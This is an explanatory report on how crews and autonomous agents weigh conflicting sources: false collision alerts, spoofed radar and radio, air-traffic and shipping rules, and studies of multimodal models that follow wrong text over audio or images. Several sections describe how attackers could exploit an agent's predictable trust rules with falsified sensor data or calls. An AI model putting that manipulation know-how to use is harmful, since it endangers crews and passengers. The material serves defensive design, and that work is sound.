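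Katz and colleagues cite a modelling estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft carries it. A pilot who switches it off loses that protection against real aircraft too. But if the pilot keeps obeying it, each sudden climb or descent disturbs nearby traffic, adds to the crew's work and could injure someone standing in the cabin.

A calculation with invented figures shows when disobeying an advisory starts to make sense. Suppose obeying does 5 units of harm, and ignoring a real advisory has a one-in-ten chance of causing a collision that does 1,000 units. The pilot should obey if the probability that the advisory is real is above 0.05. Suppose also that the pilot initially sees a 10% chance of a fault that makes every advisory false, and expects half of advisories to be false if there is no fault. After five false advisories in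 a row, the next one still has a 0.11 probability of being real. After seven, the probability is 0.03, so obeying would do more expected harm than ignoring the advisory.

Given these figures, the pilots' patience doesn't seem unreasonable. Smith and colleagues call the warnings-only setting a fair balance because it preserves some awareness of traffic. More worryingly, 22 of the 26 pilots who reduced the setting said they wouldn't trust TCAS later in the same flight, even though they might have left the interference behind by then. An agent could restore its normal level of trust once it has left the area and the system has again agreed with another source.

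The third false signal triggered no alarm. A false radio beam led the aircraft towards a landing point about 2 kilometres too far down the runway, putting it roughly 350 feet too high. The pilots could detect this from the heights on their charts and the lights beside the runway. In good visibility, 26 pilots broke off the approach, but on average only at 930 feet, little more than a minute before touchdown. The other four could see the runway well and landed anyway.

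After going around, eight pilots worked out that only the vertical guidance was wrong and kept using the same system's horizontal guidance. Nine others stopped using the system entirely and switched to satellite navigation. It would also be useful for an agent to do as the first group did and discount only the part of a source that has failed.

The setting probably affected the numbers. Each pilot flew without a real second crew member, used controls that weren't specific to an Airbus, and knew somebody might be tampering with the instruments. Pilots on an ordinary flight might take longer to suspect a false alarm. But all 30 said they would have responded to the collision alerts the same way in a real aircraft. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* also describes crews reducing or disabling collision avoidance after repeated false alerts, but cites only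 one source for this.

### What an attacker gains from a known rule

After Überlingen, regulators required pilots to follow a collision advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This rule settles in advance whether pilots should follow the controller or the instrument, but it also lets anyone who can cause a false advisory change an aircraft's flight path.

*Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) estimated how often such an attack might work. The researchers ran the standard software for ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, on 6,000 flight paths recorded around six airports. A simulated attacker triggered an alert in 44% of runs, and in 79% when the aircraft were at lower altitudes. On average, an attack moved the aircraft 590 feet from its original path, more than half of the 1,000 feet by which the Überlingen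 controller wanted to separate his two aircraft.

The attacker could not steer an aircraft at will. The figures also come from a simulation, and in 2020 Smith and colleagues knew of no publicly reported attack on a real collision-avoidance system. But the result shows a limit to what better software can do. ACAS X handles uncertain measurements better than TCAS, but this does not correct a false measurement.

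Past error rates are also a poor guide when an attacker chooses which channel fails. If the sensor is wrong in 10 of 100 accidental conflicts and the speaker is wrong in the other 90, an agent that always believes the sensor makes 10 mistakes. An attacker who knows this rule can add 50 conflicts by falsifying the sensor. The agent then makes 60 mistakes in 150 conflicts, and its error rate rises from 10% to 40%. If its designers respond by making it always believe speech, the attacker can switch to false radio calls, and the agent makes 140 mistakes in 150 conflicts.

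Believing the sensor is still much better than the other rule, but a third source that the attacker can't reach helps more. If the agent uses a source that is right 95% of the time to settle every conflict, it makes about 8 mistakes in the 150 conflicts, whichever channel the attacker chooses.

Crews facing a collision often don't have time to use a third source, so the compulsory rule is easier to defend in the air than a similar rule would be on a ship with 10 minutes left. When both aircraft carry the system, it also coordinates their manoeuvres, which an independent check can't do. This coordination works only if both crews obey, which is another reason for the rule.

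A more flexible rule can have the same weakness if it is predictable. If an agent ignored an alarm after five false ones, an attacker could set off five false alarms so that the agent would ignore a real one. The agent might do better to lower its trust gradually, look for another source each time the alarm sounds, and tell its supervisor that the alarm has become unreliable.

### Deception by voice and on the bridge

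Ordinary voice radio doesn't prove who is calling, so anyone on the channel can use another ship's name or pose as a controller and give instructions. AIS data doesn't prove who sent it either. According to Caprolu and colleagues, the possible results include invented ships, false identities, fake calls from port authorities and false man-overboard alarms.

A receiver that measures the direction of a radio signal would help the agent check who is calling. Suppose a call from the tracked ship arrives within 10 degrees of that ship's bearing 95% of the time, and other callers are equally likely to be in any direction. A call from elsewhere would then match the ship's bearing about 6% of the time. If the agent had put the probability that the call came from elsewhere at 0.05, a matching bearing would reduce it to about 0.003. But it wouldn't expose a lying officer on the tracked ship.

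The agent can also require more or less evidence depending on what a call would make it do. If it relaxes after hearing "I will keep clear of you" and the call is false, it could end up in a collision. It can act on "There is a person in the water ahead of you" with less evidence, because slowing down to look usually does little harm. But a false warning can still be dangerous if the agent responds with a sharp turn, which might put it aground or in front of another ship.

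Attackers can also falsify what the instruments show. In *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System*, Longo, Russo and colleagues (2022) showed on a simulated ship that malicious software could alter the radar picture in real time and make other bridge instruments agree with it. They also cite a 2017 case in which a security company removed targets from a ship's radar display. A missing target can be harder to notice than a false one, because nothing on the screen prompts the officer to check.

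This weakens the earlier advice to check radar against a second instrument. On many ships, the instruments share one network that accepts data from any connected device without checking it, so two displays may agree because somebody has altered both. Longo and colleagues point out that crews also look out of the window, the view an attacker would find hardest to falsify. The nearest equivalent for an autonomous ship is a camera that sends its pictures to the agent over a separate connection.

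A crew may not recognise an attack even after it has done damage. Caprolu and colleagues describe a ship with no paper charts that lost several days in port after malware blocked its electronic ones. The crew thought it was an ordinary technical fault. An agent has to stop relying on the channel in either case, so the cause may not affect its immediate decision. The cause does affect the choice of replacement, because a second device on the same network is a reasonable substitute for a broken one but a poor substitute for one that somebody has tampered with.

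### Which defences work against which errors

Designers have three main defences, which protect against different things: sources that don't share a cause of error, checks on whether a reading is physically plausible, and authentication, which proves who sent a message.

| Problem | Independent source | Plausibility check | Authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taped static ports | Radio altimeter, ground speed | Airspeed rose with the engines at idle | No help, because the transponder was genuine |
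| False satellite positions | Radar range to a fixed object | Catches a ship at an airport, but not a small shift | Helps if the satellite signals carry it |
| False collision alerts | Ground radar, if there is time | Often too slow | Helps against imitated aircraft |
| A broken promise | Radar, after a few minutes | Catches a turn the ship couldn't make | No help, because the speaker is who she claims to be |

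Authentication guards against forged messages, but it can't correct wrong data from a genuine sender. An authenticated transponder on the Aeroperú flight would still have reported the wrong altitude of 9,700 feet. An agent may also give a signed message too much weight just because the signature is valid.

It will also take a long time to arrive. In the 2019 pilot study, Smith and colleagues noted that some newer aviation data links had security built in, but that nobody had yet done similar work for TCAS. Longo and colleagues expect the weaknesses in ships' networks to persist because ships can last 40 years and are expensive to refit.

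Monitoring can start sooner. Smith and colleagues suggest comparing the messages that many ground receivers pick up, since several of them should detect a real aircraft in a consistent way. Volunteers already run networks of such receivers. For ships, Longo and colleagues built a detector that monitors radar data on the bridge network without changing the existing equipment, and report that it worked against their own attacks in simulation. An attacker who knew about the detector might be harder to catch.

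Training is the cheapest option for human crews. In the simulator trial, 28 of the 30 pilots thought practising for such attacks would be valuable, but some of them also warned that it could teach pilots to ignore or distrust their systems. Engineers who train an agent on simulated attacks run the same risk. If most collision alerts in training are false, the agent may learn to dismiss them in normal service, where a far larger share will be real.

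## Operating rules: when crews and controllers query and when they escalate

Pilots, controllers and ships' officers have written rules for some of these conflicts. Regulators added several of them after accidents, so the rules record what experienced people think went wrong and how to prevent it. They are weaker evidence that the remedies work, because nobody tests the rules in controlled trials.

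The rules also change. The FAA's *Section 1. Introduction* schedules an amendment or a new edition of the US controllers' handbook every 24 weeks, so an agent with the handbook built in would need updates as often. The latest amendment, in the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026), took effect on 9 July 2026.

### When an advisory outranks the controller

In October 2002, three months after Überlingen, the BFU asked ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, to require pilots to follow a collision advisory whatever the controller said. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. *ACAS*, a guide for controllers, says the advisory always takes precedence under the current procedures, mainly because the onboard system, TCAS, is more accurate. TCAS measures the distance to another aircraft about once a second, while a long-range air traffic radar updates about every 12 seconds. SKYbrary's *SE165* describes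 a matching US measure, which also requires crews to practise their responses in simulators.

Under the FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control*, once a crew says it is responding to an advisory, the controller must not give that crew a contrary instruction. The controller also must not assume that nearby aircraft are part of the manoeuvre or know about it. According to the FAA's *Briefing Guide* (2020), a safety meeting in 2019, 17 years after the Überlingen collision, found this rule open to misinterpretation.

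The ban on contrary instructions starts only when the crew reports the advisory. Until then, a controller can contradict TCAS in good faith, so the pilots' rule has to work even if the controller doesn't know about the advisory.

The controller is responsible for separation again once the aircraft returns to its assigned altitude. Otherwise, responsibility returns only when the crew reports that the manoeuvre is over or carries out a new clearance, and the controller sees that the aircraft are properly separated again. The FAA applies the same rule to terrain warnings. An agent could do the same by accepting "we're clear" only once the tracks confirm it.

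### When an altitude differs by 300 feet

The FAA's *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems* sets out what the controller does when the altitude readout from an aircraft's transponder doesn't match what the pilot says:

1. The controller compares the two altitudes when a track first appears and after any unreliable readout. If they differ by less than 300 feet, the readout counts as valid.
2. If they differ by 300 feet or more and the controller can't validate the readout another way, the controller stops using it to keep aircraft apart.
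3. Below 18,000 feet, the controller gives the pilot the correct altimeter setting and asks the pilot to confirm the altitude. Higher up, the controller checks that the pilot has set the standard pressure, 29.92 inches of mercury.
4. If the mismatch remains, the controller tells the pilot to switch off the transponder's altitude reporting, gives the reason and notifies a supervisor.

Suppose a pilot reports 6,000 feet but the controller's screen shows 5,600. The correct altimeter setting is 29.60 inches, and the pilot has set 30.00. Each inch changes the reading by about 1,000 feet, so the altimeter reads 400 feet too high. Once the pilot corrects the setting, the altimeter also shows 5,600. The controller has found the error without first deciding whether to believe the pilot or the transponder.

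If step 3 doesn't help, the controller removes the transponder's altitude and keeps the pilot's. That could be the wrong choice if the altimeter is faulty. But the standard wording in *5-2-15. VALIDATION OF MODE C ALTITUDE READOUT* includes the difference in feet, so the pilot at least has a reason to check the other instruments.

The check also relies on the two altitudes being able to go wrong separately. Aeroperú 603 would have passed it, because the copilot and the controller both saw 9,700 feet. The FAA also lets controllers validate a readout while the aircraft is on the ground, by comparing it with the airport's elevation. The Aeroperú aircraft would probably have passed that test too, because the tape trapped air at ground-level pressure.

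A tolerance of 300 feet is fairly generous. If two aircraft should be 1,000 feet apart and each readout is off by nearly 300 feet in the wrong direction, the real gap could be little more than 400 feet. A much tighter limit, though, would produce more queries about harmless differences.

Controllers follow a different procedure when a pilot reports that a ground navigation beacon isn't working. Under the FAA rules, they ask a second crew whether they are receiving it. If reception is normal, controllers keep the beacon in use and tell the first crew. If the second crew confirms the fault, or no second aircraft is available, controllers switch to standby equipment. A single unconfirmed report can be enough to change transmitters, which is reasonable because switching causes little disruption.

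### Eastern 401 and the duty to warn

On 29 December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet approaching Miami noticed that a landing-gear light hadn't come on. They climbed to 2,000 feet, engaged the autopilot and tried to fix the light. The autopilot stopped holding altitude, probably because one of the pilots had bumped the controls, and the aircraft began to descend slowly over the dark Everglades.

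A controller saw an altitude of 900 feet on his screen and asked how things were coming along. The crew said okay and asked to turn back towards the airport, and he approved the turn. The aircraft hit the ground about half a minute after his question, killing 101 of the 176 people on board.

The crew's answer was sincere, but they were thinking about the light. A crew flying level at 2,000 feet would have given the same answer, so the controller learned nothing about the altitude from it. If he had said his screen showed 900 feet and asked them to check, they would have had to look at an altimeter. He later testified that brief errors in the displayed altitude were common, which makes his mild response easier to understand. Procedures at the time didn't require him to warn a crew about terrain.

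The FAA requires controllers to give first priority to safety alerts and to keeping aircraft apart. If a controller is aware that an aircraft is in a position they judge too close to terrain, an obstruction or another aircraft, they must warn the crew immediately. Unlike a question, this warning can work without a reply. For a conflict between aircraft, the controller should also offer a different course of action if possible, ending with the word "immediately".

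The controller must not assume that whoever is responsible for the aircraft has noticed the danger and warned the crew. This rule guards against the kind of reasoning that led the traffic centre's operator in the Hjeltefjord to stay quiet.

The controller may stop the alerts once the pilot says action is under way. An agent, however, should keep watching until the altitude starts to rise, because a crew can say it is climbing without having checked.

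### Avianca 52 and the missing word

On 25 January 1990, an Avianca Boeing 707 flying from Colombia to New York spent 77 minutes in holding patterns. The first officer told controllers that the flight needed priority and could no longer reach Boston, its alternate airport. The controllers handling the approach never received the information about Boston.

The crew's first attempt to land failed. The captain told the first officer to declare an emergency, but the first officer told the controller only that they were running out of fuel. A controller then described a route that would take them about 15 miles away before another approach, and asked whether they had enough fuel for it. The first officer said he guessed so. The engines ran out of fuel and the aircraft crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board.

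Here the controller correctly asked about fuel, but the crew's answer was wrong. He had no sensor that could check it, because radar doesn't measure fuel, but he did have other evidence, including the crew's earlier remark about running out. The NTSB blamed the crew for managing their fuel badly and for failing to communicate an emergency. It also named the lack of standard, clearly understood terms for low fuel as a contributing factor.

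Two current rules address parts of this failure. When a crew declares "minimum fuel", the FAA requires the controller to tell the next facility and watch for anything that might delay the flight. The other covers crews who don't say "Mayday" or "Pan-Pan", the standard calls for distress and urgency. Under the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2014), a controller who was "in doubt" whether a situation was an emergency had to handle it as one. AVweb's *Declaring an Emergency* explains that a controller could in effect declare the emergency for the pilot.

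The wording has since changed, and the FAA's *Chapter 10. Emergencies* now requires the controller to "believe" that an emergency or urgent situation exists. A person might reach the same decision under either version, but a programmer might implement the two differently. An agent that puts the probability of an emergency at 0.3 is clearly in doubt, but it would be odd to say that it believes there is one. The new rule is broader in that it also covers urgent situations. The older wording is still the safer guide for a designer when treating the flight as an emergency would mainly delay other aircraft.

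One rule covers drones that depart from their plan. When a drone loses its control link, it can transmit the code 7400, and the controller finds out which programmed procedure the drone should follow. If it does something else, the FAA directs the controller to follow the emergency rule. This resembles the problem of the promised turn, except that the controller doesn't have to wait for an explanation, since nobody is on board.

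### When a ship must hold, may act and must act

Rule 5 of the COLREGs requires a lookout by sight, hearing and all other available means. Rule 7 requires crews to use all available means to judge the risk of collision, and warns against assumptions based on scanty information, especially scanty radar information. Under Rule 8, a crew that takes avoiding action must keep checking that the action is working until the other vessel is past and clear. If the crew needs more time to assess the situation, it must slow or stop the ship.

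But a ship with right of way can't simply slow down to allow more time for a decision. Rule 17, which Porathe quotes in *Safety of autonomous shipping*, first requires it to keep its course and speed. Its duties then change as the other ship gets closer.

| Stage | When it begins | What the ship does | In the crossing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must hold | The other ship has to give way | Keep course and speed | From the start |
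| May act | It becomes apparent that the other ship isn't taking appropriate action | Manoeuvre to avoid collision, without turning to port for a ship on its port side if circumstances allow | Arguably by minute 4 |
| Must act | The other ship can no longer prevent a collision alone | Do whatever best helps to avoid collision | Shortly before minute 8 |

The start of the last stage depends on how the other ship handles. Suppose it travels 0.4 miles forward while turning 90 degrees. If it starts the turn when the ships are 0.7 miles apart, it ends up only about 0.1 miles to one side of the agent's path. At 18 knots, a distance of 0.7 miles leaves 2.3 minutes before the collision.

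The officer's promise doesn't change any of these stages. The rule depends on whether her ship is taking appropriate action, so the agent may act once it is apparent that the ship isn't turning, even if she is still promising by radio that it will.

Rule 17 can also conflict with the earlier calculation of when to act. When the other ship was a ferry, a collision would have done so much harm that turning was worthwhile at minute 2, although the probability that the ferry wouldn't turn was only 0.36. The ferry's failure to turn can hardly be called "apparent" at that point, so the agent would probably have to hold its course. Rule 2 lets a ship depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger, but with 8 minutes left, the danger isn't obviously immediate. A cautious designer could have the agent change course much earlier, before there is any risk of collision and the duty to hold course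 begins.

The COLREGs also have a signal for expressing doubt without speech. Under Rule 34, a ship that can see another vessel and doubts whether that vessel is doing enough to avoid a collision must sound at least five short, rapid blasts on its whistle. The signal doesn't require a shared language or the other ship's name, but the agent still won't know from it what the other officer intends.

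Porathe points out that the rules don't give a distance or time for "early", or an angle for "substantial". He cites a Nautical Institute guideline that ships should try to pass at least 2 miles apart in the open sea and 1 mile in restricted waters. Local habits differ too. An officer on a fast ferry between Sweden and Denmark told him they kept out of the way of everything that moved, because their ship was fast and manoeuvrable. An agent that expected this ferry to hold its course could misread a helpful turn as a mistake.

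Under Rule 19, neither ship has the right to hold its course when fog keeps two ships from seeing each other. A ship that detects another by radar alone must take avoiding action in ample time if there is a risk of collision. The agent therefore needs to know whether the ships can see each other. Porathe suggests comparing camera and radar images, since a ship that is clear on radar but missing from the camera image may be in a fog bank.

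### For and against agreements by radio

The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's MGN 324 advises against relying on VHF radio to avoid collisions, because officers can misunderstand each other or waste time trying to make contact. Under the guidance, a call may sometimes be justified, but the COLREGs still take priority.

CHIRP's *Misuse of VHF radio communications and the COLREGS* adds that the greatest risk comes from agreements that contradict the rules. It says officers on ships with right of way are especially tempted to call when the other ship doesn't turn, although Rule 17 already gives them a course of action. CHIRP also worries that frequent bargaining will make officers less confident applying the rules without it.

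The opposing case starts from situations in which two careful officers can follow the rules and reach different answers. *Ship-to-ship dialogues and agreements for collision risk reduction* (Poo Argüelles, García Maza and colleagues, 2021) describes one ship approaching another from behind at an angle. At first the approaching ship is overtaking and must keep clear. At 1.8 miles, the angle between them changes enough for the encounter to look like a crossing, in which the other ship must keep clear.

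Suppose the officer on the ship ahead assesses the situation at 2.3 miles and the officer on the ship behind does so at 1.5. The first correctly concludes that the ship behind is overtaking and holds course. The second sees a crossing and also holds course. Under Rule 13, an overtaking ship remains one even if the bearing later changes, but the second officer needs to know the earlier situation to apply the rule.

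In the prototype built by Poo Argüelles and colleagues, a computer on each ship uses AIS data to identify the encounter as one of 28 types and work out which rule applies. It then exchanges standard messages with the other ship's computer. If their data match, both officers can confirm which ship should do what. If not, the computers show the officers how the data differ. The messages replace unscripted speech and go to a particular ship, so they avoid many problems with accents and mistaken identity.

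The officers are agreeing on how to follow the rules, so CHIRP's main objection doesn't apply. But Poo Argüelles and colleagues tested the prototype on only one worked encounter, with no trial at sea. Both computers also take their data from AIS, so both can use the same false position. Poo Argüelles and colleagues suggest adding other equipment as a second source. The agreement also doesn't specify how far a ship will turn.

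Porathe favours sharing planned routes earlier, so that ships don't get close enough to need the collision rules. In a simulator study he describes, 11 experienced mariners and traffic staff liked seeing other ships' intentions. We can't tell from their approval how often a displayed route would be wrong.

*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships, adopted in 2026, requires them to comply with the COLREGs, the same traffic rules that crewed ships follow. That duty doesn't settle how an agent should treat a voice call, because the COLREGs' steering rules don't mention voice radio. Rule 5's "all available means" arguably covers listening to calls, but it doesn't allow an officer's promise to suspend Rule 17.

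With three or more ships, the rules can also conflict. Lercher and colleagues give the example of a ship that must hold its course for an overtaking vessel but turn to starboard for a crossing one. Their planner ranks the legal duties where the law does and leaves the others unranked. In seven test encounters with up to four vessels, it could show that each violation was either unavoidable or due to a conflict with a duty that the law didn't rank lower. The ships' planners didn't have to disclose their private preferences, so some coordination is possible without the kind of conversation that worries CHIRP.

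### What a readback can check

In a readback, the listener repeats an instruction so that the sender can correct any mistake. Pilots read back altitudes, headings and runway clearances, and controllers have to listen for errors. Poo Argüelles and colleagues list the lack of such feedback as one cause of communication failures between ships.

A readback checks whether the listener heard a message correctly, but not whether the message is true or wise. At Überlingen, the crew acknowledged the controller's order to descend, but the order conflicted with TCAS. If 2 of every 100 messages are misheard and 1 is wrong from the start, readbacks that catch nine out of ten mishearings reduce the number of bad messages from 3 to 1.2, and most of those that remain were wrong from the start.

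An agent can get more from a readback by stating what it thinks the message means. If it replies only "You will pass astern", the officer may agree without noticing that the agent has matched her call to the wrong ship. Saying "You are the tanker 3 miles off my port bow, and you will turn to starboard and pass behind me" checks both which ship she is on and what it will do. But this takes longer, and she could still agree and then fail to turn.

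### When a police officer overrules a traffic light

Under the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, instructions from officials directing traffic take precedence over traffic lights, signs and road markings. In California, section 21462 of the Vehicle Code requires drivers to obey traffic signals unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise.

When an officer waves a driverless car through a red light, the car can read both the light and the gesture correctly. The law settles which instruction to follow, so the car mainly has to determine whether the person is an officer and whether the gesture was meant for it. A construction worker in a reflective vest, or an officer waving to the car in the next lane, could look much the same on camera.

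The officer's gesture permits the car to enter the junction, but it doesn't make the junction safe. A cyclist may still be crossing, and the car's sensors may have a better view than the officer. The car can obey by moving forward slowly and stopping for the cyclist.

Emergency officials can also contact the company instead of signaling to the car. From July 2026, a California law passed in 2024 requires companies to direct their driverless cars to leave or avoid an area within 2 minutes of receiving a message from emergency officials. The car then doesn't have to interpret gestures, but 2 minutes is too long for an officer standing in front of it.

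### Which rules a machine can follow as written

Most of these rules combine an instruction that is easy to program with a condition that isn't.

| Rule | What a machine can apply directly | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Collision advisory | Follow it over the controller's instruction | Whether obeying would endanger the aircraft |
| Altitude check | Compare the figures and carry out the steps | Which source to trust if the mismatch remains |
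| Safety alert | Warn at once and suggest a way out | When an aircraft is too close |
| Undeclared emergency | Recognise "Mayday" and "Pan-Pan" | Whether there is an emergency without those words |
| COLREG Rule 17 | Work out which ship must hold in a simple crossing | When the other ship's failure to act is apparent |
| Police directions | Put the officer above the signal | Who is an officer and what the gesture means |

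Designers can replace some of the judgement with numbers. Porathe opposes writing such numbers into the COLREGs, because no list would cover every situation, and thinks the software should supply them. He suggests studying AIS records to find out what sailors in an area treat as early or substantial action. This would help an agent behave as nearby crews expect, but the agent could also learn their bad habits. He doubts that the International Maritime Organization would accept software that kept learning at sea without certification.

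Two companies could also choose different thresholds. One might treat the other ship's failure to turn as apparent at a probability of 0.4, and the second company at 0.8. Their ships would then start avoiding action at different times in identical encounters, and an officer on a third ship could not tell from the COLREGs which to expect.

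## Laboratory tests: how multimodal models settle conflicting inputs

An agent may not follow its designer's instruction to trust the radar when it contradicts the radio. This is a particular risk for agents that run on multimodal models, which are AI models that take in pictures, sound or video as well as text. Many of these models have a modality bias, meaning they tend to follow one type of input over another, however reliable each one is.

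### How the tests work

Most researchers measure this bias by giving a model two inputs that contradict each other on one point, asking about that point, and counting how often the answer matches each input. If a speaker in a recording mentions three cats and the written transcript has five, the answer to "How many cats?" shows which input the model followed.

The count means little unless the model understands each input on its own. A model that can't make out the recording has to rely on the transcript, even if it has no bias toward text. Researchers therefore usually also test each input separately.

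Tests differ in what counts as a good answer. In some, the prompt specifies which input the model should trust, so following the other is an error. In others, the model has no reason to prefer either input, and the best response is to point out the contradiction.

### Speech against text

*When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) tested four models on 57,602 conflicts in eight languages. Each conflict paired a short recording of natural speech with a transcript in which Billa changed one number, adjective, time or negation. The prompt warned that the transcript might be wrong and told the model to answer from the recording.

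| Model | Correct from audio alone | Followed the wrong transcript | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 16.6% | 8.1% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 23.2% | 11.3% | 42.8% |
| Ultravox | 82.2% | 48.8% | 39.2% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 56.2% |

Errors in processing the audio can't fully explain why models follow incorrect transcripts. Gemini got fewer than 3% of the questions wrong when it had only the recording, but it followed the incorrect transcript nearly 17% of the time when the two conflicted.

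Billa ran a control with Gemini and GPT-4o to find out whether the models were just bad at following the instruction. Whisper, a speech-recognition program, transcribed each recording, so the model had to choose between two transcripts, with the same kind of warning about which one to trust. Billa left out recordings in which Whisper had misheard the key word. Gemini followed the wrong transcript only 1.6% of the time, and GPT-4o 0.9%. Both models could therefore follow an instruction about which source to trust, but they did so much less reliably when that source was audio.

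The wording of the warning also made a large difference. On the English and Japanese conflicts, Gemini followed the wrong transcript 19.0% of the time with the standard warning. This rate fell to 7.9% when Gemini was told to ignore the transcript completely, and to 3.8% when it was told that someone had deliberately corrupted the transcript. The rate rose to 33.0% when Gemini was told to write down what it heard before answering.

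This is less useful for the ship than it looks. Billa had falsified the transcript himself, so he could tell the model it was false. A designer doesn't know in advance which radio calls will be wrong, and an agent that treated them all as corrupt would also dismiss the correct ones.

Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, studied what happens to the speech inside Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox when the model follows the text. They identified the internal components that mattered most for answering from text, then replaced their activity with its average value. When the text and audio conflicted over an adjective, the share of Qwen2-Audio's answers that matched the audio rose from 0.33 to 0.82, so the content of the recording was evidently still available inside the model.

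Cho and colleagues conclude that the text pathway actively suppresses the audio. Their experiment more clearly supports a weaker claim, because averaging out those components also removes much of the model's information about the text. The model might then rely on the audio only because it has little other information left.

Cho and colleagues then tried a fix that needs no training. They copied the model's representation of the audio from a late stage of processing back into an earlier one, which strengthens the audio signal. Across eight languages, this raised the average share of answers matching the audio from 0.35 to 0.46. They use 0.50, an even split between audio and text, as their reference point. But choosing between the sources at random would also score 0.50, so a score closer to 0.50 doesn't show better judgement about which source is right.

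### Sound against pictures

Models that process video have a different bias. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, collected 500 videos and replaced the soundtrack in half of them with one from another video. They asked models to describe the visuals and sounds, and a separate language model graded the descriptions. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, scored 60% for describing sounds in the original videos and 23% in the altered ones.

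In one altered video, a helicopter flies over a city while the soundtrack contains a crying baby and a child speaking. The model's output described the sound of the helicopter as "clear and distinct", though it also mentioned the child.

Selvakumar and colleagues then translated the model's internal representations of the audio into words. By this measure, the model had detected 61.4% of the sounds in the altered videos. The two scores aren't quite comparable, because one checks whether the right sounds appear among scattered words and the other grades a finished description. But the internal representations clearly included sounds that the model left out of its answers.

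Vision seems to take over in the model's final layers. When Selvakumar and colleagues stopped the answer from drawing on the video in those layers, the model again described sounds almost as well as it did for unaltered videos.

Training probably explains much of this. In ordinary videos, a helicopter on screen usually comes with helicopter noise, so a model can describe the sound well without using the audio. To test this, Selvakumar and colleagues compared the model with a related one that can't process audio. About 85% of the words the first model used to describe sounds were among the second model's three most probable choices.

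Most of the sounds in this study were not speech, so the results apply most directly to a driverless car that detects a siren from an ambulance it can't see, and less directly to a ship that receives a spoken promise from an officer.

### Why text wins in some tests and vision in others

*Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a conflicting image, audio clip and written sentence, which might indicate a cat, a dog and a horse respectively. The question avoided words such as "see" and "hear", and the model could answer in its own words.

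Piao and colleagues argue that earlier tests mixed up two kinds of evidence. A photograph of a dog or a recording of barking lets a model perceive the dog directly. The sentence "This is a dog" states a proposition, whether someone types it, speaks it or puts it in an image. If a test sets photographs against typed sentences, a model that follows the photographs may prefer images in general or just direct perception.

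To separate the two, they made four versions of each of 2,000 conflicts, pairing either a photograph or a picture of a sentence with either a natural sound or a spoken sentence. They tested five models, which gave 20 combinations of model and version. The models relied on the image more than any other single source in 18 combinations, and the audio had the least influence in 18.

The strength of these preferences depended on the form of the evidence. When the audio was a spoken sentence, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the image 49.7% of the time if it was a photograph but only 12.7% if it was a picture of a sentence. Audio, by contrast, had more influence when it was in words. When the image was a photograph, Gemma 4 followed the audio 25.4% of the time if it was a spoken sentence but only 0.9% if it was a natural sound.

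Piao and colleagues suggest this reflects how developers train the parts of the model that process each input. The visual part usually learns to recognise what is in photographs, while the audio part often learns to recognise speech. If so, tests with engine and animal noises probably underestimate how much a radio call would influence an agent.

The claims that "text wins" and "vision wins" can both be true because the studies compared different inputs. Billa tested conflicts between text and speech, without images. In Tri-PvP, text usually had more influence than audio and less than the image. A ranking of images first, text second and audio last would fit both studies.

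However, the same model, given the same instruction, can favor text over vision on one set of photographs and vision over text on another. In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired photographs with typed descriptions that were wrong about one detail, and asked models to answer from the photograph. One model, Pixtral, did this in only 24% to 36% of conflicts on one set of photographs, but in 62% to 76% on another. Without a misleading description, it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly on both sets.

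### When the order changes the answer

Pixtral's figures are ranges because its answers also depended on which input came first. Li and colleagues kept the instructions in the same place and swapped only the positions of the two sources. They tested six models this way, each on two sets of 240 photographs or recordings. In all 12 cases, the model followed the photograph or recording more often when it came after the text, by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points.

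Qwen2-Audio correctly answered 98.1% of questions about one set of spoken commands when it had only the recording. When a false description came after the recording, it followed the recording 20.2% of the time. This rose to 47.7% when the description came first.

Li and colleagues told the vision models to prioritise the image if the description conflicted with it, but the effect of order was still 89% to 145% of its original size. Swapping the order usually changed little when the text was irrelevant to the question, so order matters most when the sources disagree.

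Moving the instructions can reverse the result. An earlier test design swapped the image with a block of text that also contained the task instructions and a warning, and putting the image last made Qwen2.5-VL follow it 28.6 points less often. When Li and colleagues kept the instructions and the warning in place, putting the image last made the model follow it 9.5 points more often.

Billa's prompts put the recording before the transcript, which may have affected his results. Cho and colleagues tested both orders using a synthetic-speech version of his conflicts. Qwen2-Audio followed the text about 70% of the time when the text came last, but about half the time when it came first. Ultravox favoured the text in either order. Some of the bias that Billa measured in Qwen2-Audio may therefore come from the order of the inputs, while Ultravox's preference for text seems more stable.

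In the crossing example, the radio call comes first and the radar readings follow. The newest reading deserves more weight because the ships have moved since the earlier ones, as the agent can tell from its timestamp. Its position at the end of the prompt shouldn't add any weight. If the officer then repeats her promise, her words come last in the prompt, and a model like those Li and colleagues tested might give her promise more weight again, although the radar track hasn't changed.

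Li and colleagues suggest asking the model again with the sources in a different order. If the answer changes, the agent can treat the question as unresolved. On a ship with 8 minutes left, the second run takes almost none of that time.

### Detecting a contradiction and reporting it

An agent has to notice a mismatch before it can grade it or ask about it. *CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025) tested whether models do, using 1,289 photographs, each with a caption that was wrong about one object or attribute. The model could choose the answer that matched the photograph, the one that matched the caption, an unrelated answer, or "Conflicting information – cannot answer", which was always correct.

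| Model | Reported the conflict | Followed the photograph | Followed the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
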